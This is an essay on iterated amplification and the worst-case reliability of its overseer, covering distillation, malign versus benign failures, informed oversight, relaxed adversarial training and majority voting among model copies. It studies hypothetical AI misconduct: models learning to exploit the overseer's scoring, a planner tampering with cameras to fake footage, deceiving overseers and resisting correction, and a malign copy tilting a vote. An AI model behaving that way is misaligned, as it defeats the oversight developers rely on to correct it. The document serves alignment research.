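# Worst-case reliability in iterated amplification, and relaxed adversarial training as a way to reach it

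## What is iterated amplification, and what does its overseer do?

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot perform or judge without help. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI, developed it in essays and papers in the second half of the 2010s. A person answers hard questions with help from many copies of the current model. A new model learns to give such answers by itself, and the person then repeats the process with copies of the new model. If every round works, the models become more capable while human judgment still determines what counts as a good answer.

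Around 2018 and 2019, Christiano and others argued that iterated amplification would be safe only if neither the overseer nor any model trained from it behaved unacceptably on any input that could occur. They proposed relaxed adversarial training as a way to achieve this worst-case reliability. In this approach, an adversary describes a situation where the model would fail, without having to produce an actual input that creates the situation. Training then penalises the model if an overseer judges the failure likely.

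### The missing training signal

Training needs a signal that separates better behaviour from worse. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car is driving well. But some tasks are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system. Nobody can demonstrate the right answer to these tasks or reliably grade a proposed answer by inspecting it. Waiting for the results would give a signal, but for a transit system that might take ten years.

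In practice, developers use a measurable proxy that tends to correlate with what they want. For example, they might use user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. But when training optimizes strongly for satisfaction ratings, an agent can also raise them by deceiving or manipulating users. Iterated amplification is an attempt to build a training signal for what developers actually want in these hard-to-measure tasks by combining smaller judgments that people can make.

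### Two rounds of the loop

A worked example in the 2018 paper's appendix asks which of two designs for a public transit system is better. Let H be the person and M0 the starting model. In the notation of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), Amp(M) is the procedure in which H answers a question with access to a model M.

In the first round, H asks which design would be more useful, which would cost less in total, and what could go wrong with each, sending each subquestion to a separate copy of M0. Suppose M0 is weak, so its answer on cost is little more than a guess from the price of a comparable line. H reads the three answers, decides how much money a shorter journey is worth and which risks the city should accept, and writes a verdict. H does the same for many other questions, including smaller ones such as which design is cheaper to maintain. A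 single model, M1, is then trained on all the question-answer pairs. This step is called distillation, because M1 learns to give immediately, on its own, roughly the answer that H and several copies of M0 reached together.

In the second round H takes up the transit question again and puts the same three subquestions to copies of M1. The answer on cost is better than before, because M1 learned to handle cost questions from cases in which H had split them into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. H combines the better answers into a better verdict, and training on many such verdicts produces M2. The whole scheme is the repetition of one step:

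M(n+1) = Distill(Amp(M(n)))

If distillation lost nothing, M2 would match a team of four people, with H at the top and three others in H's role underneath, each consulting three copies of M0. After ten rounds with three subquestions apiece, the equivalent team would have 29,524 people. Nobody has to assemble that team, because each round carries out only one level of decomposition. The final model doesn't have to reason by splitting questions up, either. Christiano and colleagues expect it to find its own shortcuts, and they treat the tree of subquestions as a temporary aid to training.

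Iterated amplification depends on the assumption that H, coordinating several copies of a model, does better than one copy. The paper requires only a small improvement. Ten copies that together do "10% better" than one still provide a signal to learn from, although this would be a poor result for a human team. The copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be suited to parallel work, and they don't have careers or rivalries to manage.

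The overseer supplies the answers or judgments that train the next model. In round one it is H with copies of M0, and in round two it is H with copies of M1. H chooses the subquestions and weighs the answers. The weighing depends on values, because the scheme has no external definition of a good transit system and relies on how H combines the considerations. Once the model is sophisticated enough, it may choose the subquestions too. Because the overseer is partly made of the model from the previous round, a fault in M1 can carry over into M2, which is why failures matter so much in this loop.

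### Learning by imitation and learning from scores

In the example above, the overseer writes an answer and the new model learns to predict it. Hubinger calls this version imitative amplification.

Distillation can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The new model writes the verdict on the two transit designs, and the overseer grades it. The overseer is H, assisted by copies of the previous model that check the cost figures and look for omissions. In Christiano's early sketch of such an overseer, in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a person named Hugh rates the actions of an agent named Arthur. Hugh may take a very long time over each rating, with many assistants and powerful computers, and Arthur can later serve as overseer for a more powerful successor. This approach is attractive because Hugh can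 recognise a good action that he couldn't have thought of himself.

The overseer's mistakes are more dangerous when the model is trained by reinforcement learning than by imitation. Imitation only pulls the model towards the answers in a dataset, and *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* treats the nearest thing to cheating, overfitting to that dataset, as a relatively benign fault. Under reinforcement learning, the model may learn to trick whoever assigns the scores. Suppose an overseer wrongly approves one kind of bad verdict in a thousand. An imitator will see few errors of that kind, but a model rewarded for approval has a reason to produce that kind of verdict every time. Plain imitation, however, only reaches about human performance, a limit that amplification is supposed to lift. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but suspected that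 many important applications would need a learned reward instead, so the risks of reinforcement learning still matter.

### Average cases, worst cases and kinds of failure

Average-case performance is the expected quality of a model's behaviour over the inputs it usually receives. A model that compares 10,000 pairs of transit designs and does well on 9,999 of them has an excellent average. Worst-case performance is the quality of its behaviour on the worst input that could occur. If the same model invents a safety inspection on the remaining pair, its worst case is terrible. Ordinary training and testing mostly measure the average. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger's essay on the method that later sections focus on, starts from the worry that a model could perform well throughout training and still behave "unacceptably" on some input after deployment.

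A benign failure is a result of incompetence, as when a model misreads a currency and estimates a tunnel at a tenth of its price. In a malign failure, the system competently works against its overseers' interests, as when a model skews every cost estimate plausibly and in the same direction so that one contractor wins. Both failures could cost the city the same amount, but only malign errors consistently push toward something the overseers did not want. Worst-case reliability here means that the model never crosses a line such as deception or sabotage, though it may still make honest mistakes.

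The line between innocent errors and malign behavior is still blurry in places. Suppose a system predicts what people prefer and then searches for the plan that best satisfies the prediction. A small, innocent error in the prediction steers a powerful search, and the result can look malign. Christiano hoped to sharpen the distinction by aiming for models that are corrigible, meaning disposed to help their overseers notice and correct mistakes. The standard example is an agent that switches off when its overseer presses the off button. In Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), the agent does so because the overseer prefers it, and it can predict that preference without a deep understanding of human values.

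Each round of amplification builds a more powerful combination of person and models, and values might drift a little in the process. As long as the combination remains corrigible, it keeps trying to correct the drift. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble leads back to the path. He also grants that a model has to learn corrigible reasoning, which can fail on unusual inputs like anything else it learns, and that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against such failures.

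The obvious remedy for rare failures is adversarial training, which means finding inputs on which a model fails and training it on them. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes a system that was meant to generate text in which nobody gets injured. People used a software tool to help them find cases where it failed, and the system was then trained on those cases.

### How far anyone has run the loop

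The 2018 experiments ran the loop on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm standing in for the human, H. One task was to apply a permutation (a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 items) up to 63 times and find where a given item ends up. Others included finding the shortest path through a network and evaluating a long chain of variable assignments. For the permutation task, the algorithm used the fact that applying a permutation 2k times is the same as applying it k times and then k times again. It could work out two or three applications without the model's help. Once the model had learned to do the same, the algorithm could use the model's answers to work out up to seven applications, then up to 15, and so on up to 63.

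The model learned all five tasks without ever seeing the correct answers to the full questions. It was at most modestly slower to learn than a model trained directly on correct answers, and it used about twice the computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm that split the questions, depending on the task. This is decent evidence that the loop can be stable even though the model's training target changes as it learns.

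Christiano and colleagues state that the experiments don't show whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks. The results are also average accuracies. The curriculum moved on to harder instances once the model predicted 85% of its training answers correctly, which is a sensible way to teach shortest paths but doesn't guarantee correct answers on every input. In OpenAI's announcement, *Amplifying AI training*, Christiano and Amodei described the work as exploration "in a preliminary way" and left feedback from actual humans to later versions.

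Three years later, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used feedback from people to train versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to summarise whole novels. A fixed program cut each book into chunks. The model summarised the chunks, then summarised runs of consecutive summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. Human labellers wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts. The model was also trained by reinforcement learning, using a reward model fitted to those comparisons. Labellers could judge a higher-level summary by reading the summaries below it instead of the book. Collecting the same data from people who had read each book in full would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

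The team had two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rate summaries of it from one to seven. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six and over 15% scored five, scores that human-written summaries sometimes received too. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human-written ones.

Decomposing a book into passages can hide context that the model needs. The model saw only the passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a character is asked for her hand for a dance, and it reported a marriage proposal. Errors like this carried into higher-level summaries, and whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step. Each round of training also changed the summaries that the next level received, so the model kept getting inputs unlike those it had trained on. Training on the full tree did no better than training on its first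 small branch.

Wu and colleagues present their method as a specific case of iterated amplification, but it differs in important ways. The decomposition was fixed rather than chosen by a person, and training began at the bottom of the tree. The method used real human oversight with machine help, but they skipped the last step of the loop, distilling the result into one model that maps a book directly to its summary, because that would have needed a far larger context window than the 2,048 tokens (word fragments) their models could take in.

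Deep Cogito has since used the name in a different sense. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, built on existing Llama and Qwen models and trained, the company says, by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". Amplification there means spending more computation on an answer, for instance by reasoning at length or sampling several responses, and distillation trains the model on the outcome. A successor of 671 billion parameters learns from its own reasoning chains in the same way, according to VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models*. The alternating steps are Christiano's, but the announcement describes no person who consults copies of the model and weighs their answers. The company presents freedom from an overseer's limits as the selling point. Its evidence is its own benchmark scores, which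 measure capability and provide little evidence about whether such models stay acceptable.

Other recent work uses parts of iterated amplification. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) lets a model call further models on pieces of a long prompt, and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on filtered records of a much larger model doing this. The small model learns to delegate in a single round, from a teacher that was already stronger. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds that distillation by itself is widely used in the later training stages of this year's frontier models. No frontier model is known to have gone through the full loop, in which a person and copies of the last model oversee the next one, round after round. Laboratories publish only part of their training recipes, so a private attempt remains possible.

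Some researchers doubt that the full loop would be worth running. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) lists iterated amplification among the methods for supervising stronger models, but offers an alternative for tasks that do not split easily. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) is blunter. It keeps Christiano's idea of an agent guided by its overseer's approval but rejects the training scheme, arguing that systems built this way would never become powerful enough to matter much. On that view, the loop would stall before its reliability became a pressing question, whereas the argument for worst-case reliability assumes that amplification works well enough for a failure to be dangerous.

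## Why would the scheme need an overseer that never fails?

If amplification keeps producing more capable models, an overseer that is good only on average could cause problems in three ways. The copies' mistakes could spread into its verdicts and then into the next model. Training could push the model towards the cases that its overseer misjudges. Or the overseer could approve a model that does irreversible damage the first time it meets an unfamiliar situation. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that people often conflate distinct reasons for assuming the worst. The warning applies here because the overseer would need to do something different to prevent each of these problems.

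### Errors in the parts

In the transit example, the person H bases a verdict on three answers from copies of M1. Suppose every copy understates construction costs. H could notice this only by comparing the answers with other evidence, and most of the evidence H can get also comes from copies of M1. The error passes through the verdict into M2, whose copies help oversee M3. Unless H can recheck most of the copies' work, one model's error can reach all its successors. How fast the errors grow depends on how many answers each verdict needs and whether the copies tend to err together.

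*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls the malign version of this the recursion problem: how can Amp(M) behave acceptably if M does not? Hubinger notes that the guarantee only has to cover the models that training could pass through, not every conceivable M. Developers could have an older, trusted version oversee the new one, provided the new one can't learn to deceive it before the next check.

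Wei Dai, a computer engineer who questioned Christiano about the scheme at length, thought the argument also needed a guarantee that the overseer would catch every fault in the model it trains. An overseer that performs well on average might still miss an obscure malign tendency in the new model, which would break the chain of safe models. Christiano answered that the overseer can keep looking for an input on which the new model would behave malignly. An overseer that fails to find such an input in 10% of its tests is very different from a model that does something catastrophic on 10% of its inputs.

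Dai pointed out that an overseer could do well across many models and still fail on the one that matters. In reply, Christiano proposed devoting about half of the overseer's work to checking the current model, so that an overseer that failed on that model couldn't have good average performance. Once a model seemed sound, developers could freeze it and test it for much longer.

But repeated tests only help with mistakes that vary from one test to the next. If the overseer has a blind spot, every search will miss the same inputs. Christiano's answer therefore depends on making the search easy enough for the overseer to learn, and he accepted that the approach fails if nobody can do that. He allows the overseer to make honest mistakes, even in its safety checks, as long as it never works against the people it serves.

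### Training that finds the overseer's mistakes

Honest mistakes are harder to tolerate when the overseer grades the model's answers, because reinforcement learning also rewards answers that the overseer scores too generously. If training searches hard enough to find such answers, the model will learn to give them.

Such answers very likely exist. In 2023, *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* described all machine learning systems of the time as vulnerable to adversarial attack, meaning that someone could design inputs that make them fail. It included superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, which is evidence against the common assumption that systems automatically become robust as they become more capable. An overseer built from copies of a learned model may well have similar weaknesses, even if it handles ordinary questions well.

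Christiano's 2021 essay *My research methodology* describes one way this could happen. An AI system watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after any given action. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for plans whose videos they would rate highly. If its predictions reflect a better understanding of the world than the raters have, some plans will involve gaining influence in ways the raters can't see and using it to tamper with the cameras. Faked footage can look better than any real future, so the search settles on a plan that produces it.

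This can happen even if no system set out to deceive anyone, because the search compares plans by their ratings and the deceptive plan has the best one. Christiano thought this kind of failure was pretty likely eventually, but far from certain, and that it might take a long time to appear. If he is right, the overseer must not make a mistake on any answer that training can reach, which is a much stronger requirement than a low error rate on typical answers.

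### Damage that nobody can undo

When Christiano set out the problem in February 2018, he began by arguing that a single catastrophic failure of a powerful system may quickly cause irreversible damage. So even a small probability of one may be too high.

When a model fails on new inputs, developers can usually recover by collecting the cases that went wrong and retraining it. Christiano thought this would work for most errors, but not when a model fails by dismantling the mechanism that was supposed to correct it. He used "catastrophic failure" to mean a failure that nobody could recover from, even if it happened in the lab.

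A long record of good behaviour provides less protection than one might expect. Hubinger models a system that behaves acceptably at each step with some fixed probability p, independently of the other steps. Before training, every value of p is equally likely. After n acceptable steps, the probability density of p is (n+1)pⁿ, and averaging pᵐ over it gives the chance that the next m steps will all be acceptable, which is (n+1)/(n+m+1). So the chance of at least one unacceptable step in deployment is

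m / (n + m + 1)

After a million clean steps in training, the risk of failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 steps and about 50% over the next million. Starting with every value of p equally likely is pessimistic if there are other grounds for trusting the system. But the model is optimistic in assuming that deployment looks just like training, since a system that can tell the two apart may behave differently in each.

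Rewarding acceptable behaviour during training doesn't remove the problem either, because it guarantees only average behaviour on the training inputs, which is little evidence of how the model will behave on different ones. Hubinger particularly worries that a model's skills may carry over to new situations while its objective does not, so that it competently pursues the wrong goal.

This argument applies to any system powerful enough to do permanent harm, whether or not it uses amplification. It matters for amplification because the overseer decides which models go forward, and if it misses a dangerous tendency, it may get no second chance to correct it.

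### Which failures count

Christiano wanted the overseer to avoid all malign failures, but he thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign ones in the worst case. He compared benign failures to security vulnerabilities, which an outside attacker might exploit but which don't systematically work against human values. They could still be disastrous in a high-stakes situation, much as human incompetence could. Malign failures are dangerous even without an outside attacker or other destructive technology, but he thought they were less likely than benign ones and potentially avoidable.

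Christiano thought malign failures might be easier to find than benign ones because of how training works. A malign failure uses the model's intelligence to do harm, and training develops intelligence only in the parts of a model that do something on the training inputs. The parts behind a malign failure should therefore already be active during training, under conditions where they happen to behave well. Someone who understood those parts might foresee what they would do under other conditions. A benign failure, by contrast, could come from a part of the model that training never exercised. Christiano called this reasoning extremely subtle and warned that it would be easy to get wrong.

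The restriction leads to a more general notion of acceptable behaviour. Hubinger quotes Christiano's two conditions for it. First, a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average should be good enough. Second, requiring a model always to behave acceptably shouldn't make a hard problem much harder. A model that does nothing of interest counts as acceptable. Hubinger suggests corrigibility, the absence of deception, and myopia (roughly, not planning for long-term effects) as possible standards.

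A critic who discussed the scheme with Christiano turned the first condition into a formula. Let π be the model's policy, which chooses an action a for each observation o. Let f measure how well an action performs and c how catastrophic it is. The value of the policy is then

V(π) = E[f(o, a)] − max c(o, π(o))

The first term averages performance over the observations the model is likely to receive, and the second depends only on the worst of all possible observations. A model scores well only if its average performance is high and its worst case is harmless.

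The critic doubted that this captures everything people want from an AI system. One wrong character can crash a program, so the value of getting a character right depends on whether all the others are right too. Several copies of a system may also need to make the same choice, even if either choice would be fine on its own. Christiano replied that making a system predictable is a separate problem, like making it good at chess. So a model that meets the first condition should avoid what Christiano counts as alignment failures, but may still disappoint its users in other ways.

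The second condition is plausible when a model can stay well clear of danger without performing much worse. If the transit model can't estimate the cost of a tunnel, it can decline to answer and lose some reward. Christiano hoped that models could leave a very wide margin around anything irreversibly destructive and still do their intended task. The critic objected that this won't work for a task such as preventing nuclear war, where avoiding catastrophe is part of every decision. Splitting the task into small decisions doesn't help much, because many of them could go wrong in the same direction. Christiano conceded that some risk of catastrophe is inevitable and that nobody can separate it from the rest of the task. Always behaving acceptably is therefore likely to be easiest on tasks where caution interferes little with performance, and those may not be the tasks for which people most want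 powerful AI.

### Where the line blurs

One hard case is Christiano's example of a system that searches for the plan that best fits its prediction of people's preferences. Suppose it plans a rail line and slightly underestimates how much residents mind having to move. If it compares ten plans, the error may do little harm. If it searches through billions, it will probably choose a plan that gets much of its score from the error, because the error makes such plans look better than they are. The chosen route might force whole neighbourhoods to move.

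Christiano accepted that in a system built this way, incompetence systematically works against human values. So when a system optimizes hard for a learned estimate, failures that began as honest mistakes can't be reliably separated from failures that work against human values.

Christiano hoped corrigibility would help here. A corrigible planner could still misjudge the residents, but it would make the evictions plain and let the city cancel the project. The overseer would then have to judge whether the system conceals things or obstructs correction, which is easier than judging whether its plan is the best one. He called this hope "highly speculative", and some cases would remain difficult, such as a report in which every sentence is true but which mentions the evictions only in one line on page 90.

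A narrower standard is easier to apply. In *My research methodology*, Christiano concentrates on "egregious" misalignment, where an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most people would recognise that as unacceptable. But a narrower definition also permits more harm, and might well permit the rail line through the wrong neighbourhood.

### Why the overseer was supposed to be smarter

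Even with a clear standard, someone has to recognise when a model violates it. Christiano thought that worst-case reliability was much more achievable with an overseer significantly smarter than the model in training. Such an overseer could realistically recognise a malign failure from an input and the model's output. Developers would then have the concrete goal of finding a model that never produces an output the overseer would judge catastrophically bad. He suspected that other safety researchers were so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined models much smarter than their overseers.

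Amplification is meant to keep the overseer ahead of the model, because Amp(M) should be smarter than M. But the overseer may still not know everything M knows. Suppose a model defends a computer network, and the overseer can see every bit that crosses it. A sequence of bits could look harmless to the overseer while the model recognises it as part of an attack, because training may have taught the model patterns that the overseer, working through explicit subquestions, never discovers. Christiano called the problem of giving the overseer this knowledge "informed oversight", and he considered solving it necessary both for scoring a model properly and for finding its unacceptable behaviour.

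By 2021 he had a story about how amplification could fail here. An AI system learns to predict the world by searching through a huge number of possible physical models. It predicts even events that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. The search is too complex to split into questions for assistants, so the overseer can't reproduce or check the predictions. If developers don't use the predictions, they fall behind competitors who use them. If developers do rely on them, the system may again find a plan that tampers with the cameras, and the overseer can't see the tampering.

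Christiano offered this as a plausible failure, which was enough for him to keep looking for something better. By then he was also using "worst case" more broadly. He wanted a training method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment, whatever neural networks turn out to learn. He put the chance of finding one at 25–50%.

In 2018 he already thought that the difficulty of making systems reliable in the worst case was one of the most likely reasons why aligning AI built with existing kinds of techniques might prove impossible. If researchers couldn't solve the problem even with an overseer able to identify malign failures, that would seriously call into question whether aligned machine learning was feasible. He saw possible ways forward in adversarial training, mathematical verification and inspecting a model's internal workings. All of them looked very difficult,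 but he knew of no convincing reason why they had to fail.

### Does imitation ask less of the overseer?

Dai thought the choice of training method made a large difference. Under imitation, the overseer only has to answer questions well. Under reinforcement learning, it has to score whatever answers the model produces during training, including strange ones that no careful person would write, and with enough computation one of these will exploit a flaw in the scoring. Dai suspected that researchers had not seen this problem in some experiments mainly because they had used too little computation to find the flaws.

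Hubinger saw reason for hope because the overseer is smarter than the model and can examine its reasoning. Dai replied that this helps against a model that is planning an attack, but that training itself may push the model toward exploiting the overseer's flaws. A model might follow a line of thought on an unrelated subject that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation and so scores well. Training would then reinforce that line of thought, and an overseer looking for hostile intentions would find none.

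In response, Hubinger proposed that the overseer examine how the model had changed during training. If an attack needs at least r training steps to develop, Amp(Mᵢ) can inspect the models from Mᵢ up to the one r − 1 steps later. If it finds an attack developing, developers go back to just before that point and retrain. If it is unsure, they retrain the model to be easier to understand. Hubinger expected this to work because training changes a model slowly and continuously, so there is always an earlier version that, once amplified, can oversee the current one.

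Dai wasn't convinced that future training methods would be so gradual. He also asked what looking for attacks would involve, and how anyone could know that the overseer would catch every kind. Hubinger agreed that this was the hard part and still an open question. His answer is therefore incomplete as a defence of reinforcement learning.

It then emerged that they had different schemes in mind. In Hubinger's version, the model learns its answers by imitation, reducing its average distance from the amplified system:

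L = E[‖M(x) − Amp(M)(x)‖]

A separate signal trains the model to be transparent and lets the overseer verify that the model is doing the right thing. Dai was much more optimistic about this arrangement, because a model could game only the transparency signal. But he understood that Christiano and Ought, a research organisation working on ways to split up questions, planned to use reinforcement learning for the answers too. Hubinger mostly agreed with Dai that this added danger, and was more sceptical than Christiano about giving up imitation.

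Christiano argued for reinforcement learning because he thought imitation would eventually stop working. After enough rounds, no single model can copy the amplified system exactly, but reinforcement learning lets a model look for a good answer of its own. He also thought developers would have to fix the flaws in the overseer's scoring anyway, because a competitive system must be able to search many possible actions for the one with the highest estimated value, and that search can exploit the same flaws. Dai answered that an overseer can adapt such a search to the situation, for instance by considering fewer candidates, whereas developers have to choose the safeguards on reinforcement learning in advance.

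Imitation can also resemble reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) described the goal of distillation as finding the answer that the amplified overseer would rate highest. Dai objected that an imitator should give the answer that the amplified system gives. The two methods differ in this way as long as the amplified system reaches its answers by ordinary reasoning. But if H generates a thousand verdicts and picks the one that the copies rate highest, that verdict may be one that fools them, and M2 will learn to imitate it. H could avoid this by searching less, though that might make the system less capable.

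Imitation therefore makes the overseer's scoring mistakes less dangerous, if the overseer searches carefully. It protects much less against a model that behaves well on every training input but malignly on some other input. Christiano argued that even under pure imitation the overseer would need to know what the model knows, because a model that reproduces the right answers may still have learned to pursue something else.

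## Can a reliable overseer be built from unreliable parts?

In iterated amplification the overseer is a group, and one bad member can ruin its work. Suppose H builds a verdict from ten answers, each with a 1% chance of being malign, and a single malign answer spoils the verdict. The chance of a spoiled verdict is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. A model that learned from such verdicts would also fail about 10% of the time, and if H then built each new verdict from ten of that model's answers, more than 60% of the new verdicts would be spoiled.

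Starting with a much more reliable model only delays the problem. Suppose each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. After six rounds of splitting each task into ten, every verdict depends on a million decisions, and the chance that at least one of them fails is about 63%.

Christiano drew attention to this problem in October 2016. The calculation is pessimistic, because H may notice and reject a malign answer, but splitting questions doesn't by itself make H better at noticing. To keep one model's faults from spreading to its successors, he proposed two additions to the loop. Reliability amplification combines copies of an agent that fails at random into a group that fails less often. Security amplification addresses inputs that make the agent fail consistently, by combining copies into a group for which such inputs are harder to find.

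### Voting among copies

Reliability amplification puts the same question to three copies. They discuss it, each proposes an answer, and each then approves as many of the three proposals as it likes. The group adopts the proposal with the most approvals, choosing at random if there is a tie. If each copy is malign with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of the three are malign is

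3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 3ε²

So an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%.

This best case assumes that two sound copies always defeat one malign copy. The probability that a group has exactly one malign member is about 3ε. If the sound copies couldn't tell good proposals from bad ones, the malign proposal would win a third of the time, and the group's error rate would be ε, the same as a single copy's. Christiano hoped that sound copies could do at least somewhat better than chance, in which case repeating the procedure could still reduce errors a lot.

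Whether majority voting is enough depends on how much splitting a task increases the error rate. If the error rate is ε at the start of a round, splitting a task into ten parts raises it to about 10ε, and a perfect three-way vote then brings it to about 3(10ε)² = 300ε². The error rate therefore falls only if ε is below 1/300, or about 0.33%. A model that starts at 0.1% gets down to about 0.03% after one round and about 0.003% after two, while a model that starts at 0.5% goes up to about 0.7% and then to more than 1%. The scheme therefore needs a model that is already fairly reliable.

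Christiano expected votes in practice to divide the error rate by some factor R, which is a weaker effect than squaring it. A vote also costs some capability, because the copies spend effort on debate. Call this cost Δ, and suppose that splitting raises capability by Δ′ while multiplying the error rate by R′. Capability and reliability can then rise together if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

With R′ = 10 and R = 4, for example, it takes about 1.7 votes to undo the damage from one round of splitting, so that round must add more than 1.7 times the capability that one vote takes away. Christiano called the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". He thought voting was essential if models learn by imitation, but less important under reinforcement learning, which he expected to tolerate a small error rate in the overseer.

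Engineers had the same idea long before. John von Neumann proposed a model of computers with unreliable components in 1952, and Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, worked out how much noise certain machines of this kind can tolerate. In von Neumann's design, three-way votes alternate with steps of computation, much as Christiano's votes alternate with splitting. But the component that counts the votes can fail too. If each of its inputs is wrong with probability a, and the component itself errs with probability δ, its output is wrong with probability

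(1 − δ)(a³ + 3a²(1 − a)) + δ((1 − a)³ + 3a(1 − a)²)

With a = 1% and δ = 0.1%, this comes to about 0.13%, mostly from the counting component's own error. Von Neumann showed that his design works if components err less than 0.73% of the time. If they err a sixth of the time or more, a vote is less reliable than its inputs. Even in a machine that works, the final output can't be more reliable than the last component. An overseer's error rate therefore can't be lower than that of whoever makes the last judgment, which in most versions of the scheme is H.

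### What the vote takes for granted

Von Neumann's components each produce a single bit, but an overseer has to give open-ended answers. Christiano pointed out that voting is harder when a question has many good answers. Suppose an agent picks at random from 100 answers, 99 of them good and one bad. If agents with different good answers can't recognise each other's as good, voting can't separate the bad answer from the good ones, so it can't push the error rate below 1%.

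Long tasks add to the difficulty. In the transit example, three copies might each start planning a good network around a different main line. Once the group adopts one copy's first step, the other two may not understand the plan well enough to take over if that copy later fails. The copies would have to agree on a plan that any of them could continue.

The copies also need roughly equal abilities. A malign copy that was much cleverer than the other two could win the discussion. Even if its own proposal lost, it could tilt the vote towards the worse of the other two. The copies also have less time to think about the question, because they spend some of it criticising each other's proposals. Christiano didn't know whether a group could make up for that.

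### A million steps without an error

Voting can work very well when these difficulties are absent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, produced one move per call. For each call it was given the current arrangement, the previous move and a written strategy for the whole puzzle. The system sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other.

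Suppose the model gets a move right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative. If the winning answer needs a lead of k votes, the chance of getting all s moves right is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

Without voting, a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in a million moves. Requiring a lead of two votes would still leave a 65% chance of failure, but requiring a lead of three would cut it to about 0.1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even very long tasks don't need many votes per step. In the actual run, the system solved the puzzle without any errors.

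The model's errors weren't fully independent, though. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves when they accepted every answer. The number fell when they discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, which they treated as signs of confusion. One move took 18 rounds to decide.

The puzzle also avoids most of the problems that worried Christiano. Under the given strategy, every move has one right answer, and the researchers supplied the plan, so the copies don't have to agree on one. None of the errors were malign. The experiment is good evidence that voting can remove random slips from a very long task, but it provides little evidence about an overseer who has to decide how to split up an unfamiliar question. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems can be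 split finely enough.

### When models make the same mistake

On more varied questions, models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time.

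Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. But the errors of more accurate models also coincided more, even when the models came from different developers. So improving the copies in an overseer could reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to outvote.

Kim and colleagues also had some models mark other models' answers. Each marker gave less accurate models higher scores than they deserved, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. An overseer built from copies of the previous model could approve the next model's mistakes in the same way.

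*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) measured how shared errors affect a majority vote by giving 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

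The majority vote was clearly more accurate than the average model, which scored only about 75%, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is a little too strong. But if 15 models with that accuracy had made independent errors, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Most of the possible gain was lost because the models erred on the same questions. A few of these shared errors came from a flaw in the test, which included questions that depended on documents the models hadn't received.

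*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a finer measure. Each model answers each question five times, and the researchers compare how often two models give the same wrong answer with how often other models' wrong answers match on that question. This helps show whether the two models match because they are alike or because the question has one tempting wrong answer. The distinction hardly matters for a vote, because either can produce a wrong majority.

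All three studies compared different models. Copies of a single model vary less, so their errors probably coincide even more. The studies measured ordinary mistakes, and malign failures might follow a different pattern. But if training has given a model a malign tendency, every copy has it too.

### Inputs that mislead every copy

Voting increases the chance of failure when an input is likely to mislead every copy. If each copy has a 90% chance of failing on some question, a majority of three fails about 97% of the time. Christiano imagined that one day in a million he might feel an urge to watch the world burn. A group of his copies could easily outvote the one that felt it. But what he called an attack, such as an argument clever enough to talk one copy into sabotage, would work on ten copies too.

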